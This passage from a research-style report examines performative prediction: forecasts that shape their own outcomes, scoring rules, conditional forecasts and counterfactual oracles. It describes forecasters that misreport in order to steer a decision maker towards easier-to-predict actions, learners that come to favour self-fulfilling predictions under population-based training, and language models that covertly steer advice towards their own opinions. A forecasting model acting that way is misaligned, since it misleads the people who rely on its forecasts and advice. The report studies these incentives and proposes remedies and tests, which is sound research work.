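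A forecaster that represents its influence can therefore be less honest than one that doesn't. But if it knows the rule and aims for accuracy, it can solve f = 0.2 + 0.5f and immediately publish an honest forecast of 0.4.

The retrained service gives the same answer without representing its own influence. If someone else published a forecast of 0.9 in its place, the probability would rise to 0.65, but the service's estimate would still be 0.4. Similarly, a world model that has learned the average transition under the behaviour policy is right only while that policy continues. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that can't be shown to be suboptimal using the data it produces.

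### Several accurate forecasts, or none

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to changes in the model. Otherwise, retraining may never converge.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which no forecast is accurate. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a Covid-19 wave is above one half, and the distancing prevents the wave. If the forecast is one half or less, they don't impose distancing and the wave occurs. A forecasting service that retrained after each season would alternate between forecasts of 0 and 1.

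If the probability of an event changes continuously with the forecast, at least one accurate forecast exists, but there may be several. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they think a run is likely, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. Under the paper's formula for how readers respond, retraining from any forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and from any forecast above 60% to 90%. The system's first forecast would then largely decide whether the bank survives. Both final forecasts have the same squared loss, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one that is better for the bank.

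*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss, when loss is measured on data that the model itself has affected.

### Scores for honest forecasts

Forecasters are commonly scored with a *proper scoring rule*, under which an honest forecast has the best expected score. Squared loss and log loss both have this property, but only if the forecast can't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there is a situation where exactly one forecast is accurate but a different forecast scores better. They also show that if the response to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, leaving aside forecasts that rule out some outcome entirely.

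The errors can be large. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes and a random linear response, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.100. The responses weren't fitted to the readers of any real forecast.

A special scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if there are only two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the stakes then vary enormously between forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

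Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts. In the Covid-19 example, "a wave without distancing, and no wave with it" is correct whatever the policy makers do. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works in general if the forecast is connected with the outcome only through the condition. If people also stay at home on their own after reading the forecast, a condition that mentions only official policy is not enough.

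Conditional forecasts can create a new incentive to misreport, because they can influence which condition comes about. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, illustrates this with a choice between two actions, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with 25%. The decision maker picks the action with the higher forecast, and the forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. Honest forecasts lead to the first action and an expected score of −0.69. If the forecaster claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision maker picks the second, and the expected score improves to −0.56. The false forecast is never tested, because the decision maker doesn't take the first action.

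Hudson's remedy is to use two or more forecasters and reward each one for its score minus the average score of the others. A shift towards a more predictable action then benefits all of them equally, so no forecaster gains from causing it. Hudson proves that if the forecasters know the true probabilities, the decision maker can always identify the best action and gets an honest forecast for it. In a small simulated environment, training on this score also removed manipulation that the models had already learned.

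### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

A learner might exploit the influence of its predictions even if nobody designed it to. Abram Demski explored this possibility in a 2019 short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a machine that answers questions about the future. In the story, an engineer worries that the machine will come to favour self-fulfilling predictions.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that such a machine would probably lack the necessary self-awareness. Its world model might include a device called Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate forecasts, but it would treat this device like any other object, because nothing in ordinary training marks the device as the learner. If a question depended on the device's next answer, the machine might begin an endless series of simulations of itself, or use a rough description of how the device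 usually behaves.

In the comments, the user evhub objected that a simplicity bias would instead favour a learner that identifies itself with the device. If the learner has to model the device in detail to fit the data, it contains the same information twice, in the machinery that makes its predictions and in its description of the device. A model that uses one copy for both purposes is shorter. Maxwell answered that the machinery is not part of the data, so a learner that compresses the data has no second copy to merge.

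The dispute depends on the length of the whole model, including the machinery. If the data require a detailed model of the device, evhub is right, but otherwise a model that leaves the device out is shorter still. A simplicity prior could therefore favour leaving the device out at first and self-identification later. Self-identification also requires a learner that can reuse its own machinery, and running time may prevent that.

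In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy showed that a predictor can drift towards self-fulfilling predictions without any self-model. The predictor chooses between outcomes A and B by sampling from its estimated frequencies. B always happens when it predicts B, and A happens 99% of the time when it predicts A. The predictor assumes that its predictions have no effect and only counts outcomes. When it predicts B a fraction p of the time, B happens a fraction 0.01 + 0.99p of the time, which is slightly more than p unless p is 1. The predictor therefore ends up predicting B every time, without ever comparing how reliably the two predictions fulfil themselves.

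### When training rewards influence

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, drew a distinction that much of the disagreement depended on. If the training data exist before the learner makes any predictions, training can't reward the learner for influencing outcomes. If the learner makes live predictions and its score depends on what happens next, training may reward that influence, depending on the method.

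Ordinary gradient descent treats the outcome as fixed when it calculates how to change the forecast. In the worked example, training stops at 0.4 because the average gradient there is zero, even though the true slope of the loss is 0.1, since a lower forecast would also make the event less likely. Reinforcement learning instead tries different forecasts and reinforces those that receive good scores. The scores already reflect any influence on the outcome, so the method can reward influence without a model of it.

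| How the forecaster learns | Does training reward influence? | Forecast it moves towards in the example |
|---|---|---|
| From past events, without published forecasts | No | 0.2 |
| By retraining on the results of its published forecasts | No | 0.4 |
| By reinforcement learning, with a squared-loss score after each published forecast | Yes | 0 |
| By repeated copying of the lowest-loss forecaster, when each has its own readers | Yes | 0 |

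Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested the effect of the training method. In their simplest experiment, the learner consists of two numbers, its predictions for two targets that average zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second target, that prediction becomes less accurate, but the first target has no random variation at the next step and so is easier to predict.

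Learners trained only by gradient descent almost never made this trade. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often moved to predicting above 0.5. Two numbers can't represent the learner's influence on the world, so this result came entirely from selection. A predictor that benefits from its influence may therefore have no model of that influence.

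In the second experiment, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the current reward by 0.5 and raised the next one by 1. The agent was supposed to maximise only the current reward, which meant defecting. Agents trained with a basic reinforcement learning method defected, but adding population-based training again made the agents cooperate.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, also failed without any selection in three of five runs, where the agent cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. An agent that has been cooperating usually cooperates again, so it mostly cooperates in rounds that follow cooperation, which have higher rewards. It then credits the current action with a benefit that came from the previous one. The agent that learned from recordings to expect a friendly bear whenever it planned a hug made a similar mistake.

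Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed readers' interests and determined which readers stayed. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of readers faster and shifted their interests further. This additional change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The researchers tried rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of each learner's influence went to its successor. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the first two experiments but didn't work for the recommender.

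A predictor's influence on outcomes can also matter when training never rewarded it. Hudson points out that a model trained only on historical events might recognise, once people use it, that its forecasts affect outcomes. If it has learned to search for the forecast with the best expected score, it could then choose a forecast for its effect on the outcome. Unlike the two-number learner, this model would need to represent how its output influences outcomes.

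### Forecasts that nobody reads

One way to remove the incentive is to score a forecast only when it has no readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, an AI system that answers questions under this rule. On a small, random share of occasions, which they call erasures, an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. On all other occasions people read the answer, and the reward is zero. The reward is

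R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The best answer is then E(F | E), the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. In the worked example, the oracle would answer 0.2, and the probability would rise to 0.3 once people read it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. An accurate public forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero only when nobody read the forecasts.

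The oracle's predictions thus leave out the effects of its own output by design. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this is safer because the actual state of the world doesn't affect the reward, so the oracle has nothing to gain by changing the world. The answers are also useful as warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can prevent from coming true.

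The method has practical drawbacks. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, the oracle gets one training example per hundred questions. To learn whether a medical treatment works, it needs doctors to try the treatment even when they haven't seen the oracle's answer. People also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* offers a variant in which erasures occur only in the model that the system uses for planning.

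### What language models know about their influence

AI forecasts are now good enough that many people have reason to act on them. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an AI system led the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared professional forecasters with the best AI systems and found the professionals ahead by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the abilities that researchers still need to test.

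High scores in these contests don't show that a forecaster represents its own influence, because one forecast among many may have little effect on the outcome. It is also uncertain how much public forecasts affect outcomes. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that prediction-market prices can encourage the outcome they indicate, or prevent it if a likely winner's supporters decide not to vote, but it leaves open how large these effects are.

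The way AI forecasters are trained may do little to make them model their own influence. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes a language model that wrote several forecasts for each of a set of questions from the prediction market Polymarket, then learned from rankings of those forecasts. The events had already happened, so the forecasts couldn't change them. This training method corresponds to the first row of the table of training methods.

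A language model can still learn about the influence of forecasts by reading. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the industry. But a model that can explain this history may not apply the lesson to a forecast it is about to make.

There is better evidence that language models influence their users. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that AI answers can strengthen or weaken people's beliefs even when people don't change their position. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) measured the opinions of six models and how much those opinions affected their replies. The models could argue either side about equally well when assigned one, with almost no trace of their own opinions, but when asked for advice they steered it towards those opinions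 without making this clear. The study also looked for these opinions in the models' internal activity, which could show that a model represents its own opinion, but not that it represents what its advice will do to the user.

A short search for this report found no direct test of whether language models account for their influence on users or on the events they forecast. The search did not cover the models' influence on other agents or on later models trained on their text.

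A simulated market with the rule from the worked example would be enough for forecast events. Researchers would give a model records of past forecasts and outcomes without stating the rule. They would choose some of the published forecasts at random, because otherwise the model couldn't use the records to distinguish a forecast's influence on the outcome from the predictive value of the evidence behind it. The model would then make a forecast under three conditions.

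| Condition | Ignores all influence | Knows that forecasts have influence, but not that its own do | Represents its own influence and is accurate | Represents its own influence and minimises squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will see the model's forecast | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Only another forecaster's 0.9 will be public | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| The model's own forecast will be public | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

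The third condition distinguishes knowledge about forecasts in general from a self-model that includes the learner's own forecasts. A forecaster retrained on the results of its own published forecasts could still reach 0.4 by repeating a learned answer, so the test should use a model without that training.

To test whether a model can predict its effect on users, researchers could randomly assign people to receive one of two replies it had written, then measure the difference in what they decide. The model would predict that difference beforehand. It would also make predictions for pairs of replies written by another model, to check whether its predictions reflect anything particular to its own influence or only persuasion in general. Researchers could also check whether the model's predictions of a user's decision account for its earlier advice when nobody mentions that advice.

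Tests with other AI agents would be easier, because researchers can restart an agent from the same state and change only the message it receives. They could then compare the actual change in the agent's behaviour with the change the model predicted.

To test whether a model can predict how its writing affects later models, researchers could train two copies of a small network on different texts by that model. Before the training, the model and other models would each predict from those texts how the copies' answers will differ. To test whether the model uses this knowledge when it writes, researchers could truthfully tell it that some of its texts will become training data and others won't, then look for differences between the two groups that would change what a later model learns.
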